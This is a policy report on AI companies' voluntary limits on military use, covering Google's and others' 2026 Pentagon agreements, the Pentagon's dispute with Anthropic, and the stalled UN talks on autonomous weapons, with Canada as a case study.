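On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and mentions no limits set by the suppliers. Google had made its deal in April, eight years after giving up Project Maven.

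Some of Google's staff had tried to stop the agreement. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner described an internal campaign in which he lobbied Jeff Dean, the senior Google researcher who had signed the 2018 pledge as an individual. Turner also drafted limits and oversight rules for government AI contracts, and experts in military and surveillance law reviewed them. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, nobody at the company evaluated his draft, and Google then signed quietly. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Hassabis told staff that the AI principles "haven't changed", which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 deletion unless he meant the revised principles.

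In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human".

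Google's managers gave way to protesters in 2018 but not in 2026, probably because refusing the work had become far riskier. In 2018 they only had to let one contract run out. By April 2026 "any lawful use" was the standard term for all of the department's AI contracts, so rejecting it could have meant giving up the whole line of business. They had also just watched the government punish Anthropic, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the designation. Signing was also less embarrassing, because seven other companies accepted similar work in 2026, whereas Google had faced the Maven protests largely alone. Since Google had deleted its weapons clause a year earlier, protesters could no longer accuse it of breaking its own rules.

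### The Pentagon's case against limits set by suppliers

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He and Trump argued that those decisions belong to the elected president and the people he appoints. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, made a more careful argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier cannot keep control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on without creating uncertainty in operations. The D.C. Circuit majority similarly worried that overly constrained models might shut down in the middle of a mission, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

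Michael offered one piece of evidence for the charge of a veto. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied wanting any role in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role beyond its usage policy.

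The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. In a statement quoted by the radio station WFMD, spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was true, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits.

The Pentagon is right that voters cannot remove Amodei or Pichai, but "any lawful use" does not give the decision to voters' representatives either, because Congress has written little law on the subject. Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on technology policy at Oxford, made this point. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, she noted that the Pentagon directive requiring rigorous testing of autonomous weapons before deployment is internal policy, which the department can rewrite without a vote. She also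 thought contract terms, Anthropic's method, were a poor substitute for proper rules. Her argument favours legislation, which Gariepy also wanted.

The Pentagon's objection applies less to Clearpath's kind of promise, since Thayer concedes that a supplier may decline work. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying Claude but restrict how the buyer used it. It had little choice but to restrict use, since the same model that plans logistics could also help pick targets.

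### Whether voluntary pledges are worth making

Sceptics can point to Google as proof that a company can withdraw its pledge at will. Defenders reply that breaking a public promise harms the company. Both OpenAI and Google retreated with as little publicity as possible, which suggests that they expected criticism. Both were criticised, but neither restored the old wording, and the harm to them was real but small. Anthropic would probably have suffered more for backing down, because it had presented its limits as part of the reason it exists.

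A second argument is that rivals will take any work a company refuses. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's agreement followed within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The German broadcaster DW noted Anthropic's absence from the agreements of 1 May. Still, a refusal may influence the terms a rival agrees to. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful" clause but, according to Rosen, negotiated safeguards, including a prohibition on directing fully autonomous weapons. The contract was not public when Rosen wrote, so she could not say how far the safeguards went. Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though he apologised for the memo's tone after it leaked.

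Secrecy also makes it very hard for outsiders to check compliance. According to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), The Intercept had to sue to see the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the government blacked out much of what it released. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told Biddle that the documents appeared to be the first to describe how closely the companies' engineers work with the military. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that Congress also lacked information about how the military uses these tools.

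Even the supplier may be unable to check whether customers follow its limits. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and the company could neither see the department's prompts nor block a prohibited use. Clearpath had a similar problem with customers who armed its robots. Defenders of pledges have no good answer to this, because a public promise does not open classified systems to inspection.

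The Anthropic case added a newer objection, that a state can punish a company for keeping its word. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Rosen warned of a chilling effect across the industry, and Henderson predicted that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Exclusion by government order is a much heavier penalty than the lost contracts Gariepy had expected.

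A written limit gives employees and judges something to cite. Turner asked how anyone who had signed a pledge, presumably the 2018 one, could stay at DeepMind. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, one of more than a dozen on the company's side listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Lin considered it significant that the department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for months, and granted the company a top-secret clearance, without calling the restrictions a security risk. But a written limit can also count against the company that keeps it. The D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic's refusal to drop its exclusions as a lawful reason to shut the company out.

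Defenders also hope that pledges show governments that industry would accept binding rules. Anthropic's stand is weak evidence that it would accept such rules on weapons, because Amodei asked for better oversight and more research, and the trade associations that backed the company were defending contractors in general. Clearpath's letter is better evidence because the company asked for a law that would bind it, but governments have yet to agree on a treaty.

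## The treaty Clearpath asked for, 2014–2026

Clearpath's 2014 pledge applied only to Clearpath, and no law stopped other companies or government laboratories from building the weapons it had renounced. A treaty could stop them, because governments that joined would have to give up the weapons and prevent companies in their territory from making them. Clearpath's rivals in those countries would then face the limit it had accepted alone. A law would also spare Gariepy from having to decide doubtful cases himself, which he did not want to do.

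However, a treaty binds only the states that accept it, and those states can withdraw. In an October statement to the UN General Assembly, Canada (2025) regretted the first withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines.

### From informal meetings to a draft text

Parties to the CCW can add protocols to it, each on one kind of weapon. It has five, and campaigners wanted another for autonomous weapons. In 2013 the parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The meeting took place in 2014, and 87 countries attended. When Clearpath published its letter that August, the parties had not yet decided whether to continue the talks, as Robohub noted. The talks did continue, and a formal group of governmental experts, open to every party, took over in 2017. At first its mandates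 lasted two years each, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

In 2019 the parties agreed on a set of non-binding guiding principles. The first is that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". States could accept this without changing anything they did.

In 2023 the parties gave the group a more ambitious task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The group produced a draft, known as the rolling text, which proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control" over these weapons. In September 2025, 42 states supported negotiating from this text, and by March 2026 more than 70 did, over half the parties (Martin, 2026, *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only by leaving open what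 kind of instrument it should lead to, according to a United Nations transcript. That day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted the next conference would agree on rules.

Meanwhile the General Assembly, which needs only a majority, had taken up the subject. In 2023 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution by 164 votes to 5, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that the full Assembly then adopted it with 152 votes in favour. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted another resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and the United Nations press service listed Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the opponents. On 1 December 2025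 it adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

These majorities are large, but Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations. A government can vote for one and still oppose a treaty.

### How one state can block a mandate

In the CCW, a decision passes only if none of the 128 parties objects. This rule applies to opening negotiations, concluding them, and setting the agenda. In November 2025 the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings. Canada had to submit its prepared speech as a working paper instead.

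One argument for the consensus rule is that a treaty the main military powers reject would not restrain the armies best able to build autonomous weapons. Canada (2019) valued the CCW for its "capacity to balance security needs and humanitarian concerns". But a state that wants no treaty can use the same rule to block one indefinitely.

The convention contains a way around this. Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained before the conference that, under Article 8, any state can propose negotiating a protocol, and a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree. States outside the CCW could also attend. By March, more than 65 states supported the rolling text, but in November supporters of a treaty sought a consensus mandate first.

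### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations and wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to the Guardian's account as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Early in the week, a clear majority supported a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

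Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, which Arete News described as a dispute over observers' rights (*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates had to continue informally to get round its veto. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines, Foulkes reported for NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026).

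*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening, he wrote, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disagreement, around every operative part of the 2028 plan. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" rather than "negotiate", and to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday and into the night, the treaty's supporters gave up one phrase after another. At about two in the morning they offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer had to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3.30 neither phrase was in the text.

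The parties announced the compromise at 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. They will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus, and a group of experts will report in 2028. The instrument may be binding, optional or a mixture. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that a Brazilian diplomat told Politico supporters had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing.

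Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said the glass might be "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted that states had not agreed on a clear negotiating mandate. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year".

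The campaigners' verdict fits the text better than Nakamitsu's, though she has a point if the alternative was no mandate at all. The parties dropped the only words that committed them to forbidding anything, and a binding protocol in 2028 would again need the consent of Russia and the United States. Paul Hannon, who had praised Clearpath's courage in 2014, commented under Løvold's article that the routes to a treaty "do not lead through the CCW".

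### The case against new rules

Russia and the United States argue that existing law suffices, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026. Humanitarian law already requires armies, whatever weapons they use, to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions before attacking. On this view, a commander who uses a machine that cannot meet these requirements already breaks the law, and a new treaty would either repeat existing rules or ban weapons that could be used lawfully. Russia doesn't present itself as an opponent of the process. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate told the General Assembly in October 2025 that Russia remained dedicated to its CCW obligations, and welcomed the expert group's "meaningful work".

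Campaigners say Russia and the United States are opposed simply because both are developing such weapons and want no restrictions on them. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the conference. Diplomats told the Guardian that in Geneva Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, though less openly. France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany asked for an "international instrument". Both had endorsed a November 2025 paper by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) on behalf of states ready to negotiate, so counting those states overstates how many would insist on a binding treaty.

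The legal argument against a new ban is stronger than campaigners tend to admit. In its commentary on the guiding principles, Canada (2022) says it believes that nobody could use fully autonomous weapons in compliance with humanitarian law, and concludes that it should work for a ban. But if Canada is right about the law, using these weapons is already illegal.

A treaty would set a common limit for all states. Under the present rules, each state reviews the legality of its own weapons and can decide that its latest drone is lawful, much as Clearpath's managers decide what their pledge covers. Existing law also places duties on people and states, not on machines, and the expert group's chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that some states want new rules to close the resulting gaps in accountability. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, raised a moral objection that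 could not be resolved by legal review. She told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is a moral red line and "not something that you can fix with better technology". Some of Gariepy's objections in 2014 were also moral.

### Canada as a test

Clearpath's example was more likely to sway Canada's government than any other. The country's defence department was a Clearpath customer, and its diplomats heard Gariepy speak at the UN in October 2014. At the time Canada had no declared position, and its foreign and defence ministries were still discussing the matter internally.

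The Canadian government did not adopt the goal of a ban until more than five years after Clearpath's pledge. *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, describes Canada as "more an observer than a participant" in Geneva during that time. On 13 December 2019, the prime minister's office published its instructions to the new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, which told him to "advance international efforts to ban" fully autonomous weapons. Mines Action Canada, which had accused the government of "waffling" for years, called this big news.

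Canada did little about it. In *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*, Project Ploughshares criticized the country for saying nothing on the subject during a week of CCW sessions in September 2020. In March 2022, Canada joined the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea in proposing apparently voluntary principles. It did not sign a proposal, backed by another 23 countries, for limits on certain weapons. Project Ploughshares concluded in *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* that the government had never implemented the 2019 instruction.

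Canada's later statements are even more cautious. It did not vote against the General Assembly's resolution in 2024, as three states did. In its October 2025 statement, it said that autonomous weapons must comply with humanitarian law, which the United States and Russia also accept, and did not mention a ban. In a working paper that November, Canada (2025) called for "meaningful human control where it is required" but not for a treaty. It also did not join the 44 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in a paper that month. In July 2026 Martin described Canada's position as "studied ambiguity", saying that it supported a ban in words but gave no concrete support to negotiating binding rules and set no meaningful limits at home. In November 2026 Canada was not among the seven countries that proposed a treaty.

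Canada's alliances probably explain this better than anything a company did or didn't do. Four of the five countries Canada joined in 2022 resisted binding rules in 2026.

### Whether company pledges moved governments

The 2019 instruction is the one Canadian decision that Clearpath might have influenced, but no published evidence connects them. A more likely influence is a November 2017 letter in which 200 Canadian AI experts urged the government to act. The following June, an MP cited the letter in Parliament, asked when the prime minister would answer it, and complained that national policy amounted to a single sentence in a defence paper (openparliament.ca, 2018). The MP's question did not mention Clearpath or any other company's pledge, and it does not show that the letter persuaded the cabinet.

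In the 2023 resolution, the General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect the views of industry, scientists and civil society, and in a November 2025 paper Canada praised industry's "crucial role" in the talks. These are general courtesies, and no delegate or minister appears on record as giving a company's pledge as a reason for supporting a treaty, not even the founders' 2017 letter, which was addressed to the CCW.

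The pledges may have carried so little weight because they did not address Russia's and the United States' legal arguments or their suspected motives. Companies could credibly tell governments, as Gariepy did in 2014, that a ban would not damage civilian robotics. That would help persuade a government worried mainly about its technology industry, but Russia and the United States argued from military law, and their critics suspected them of wanting the weapons.
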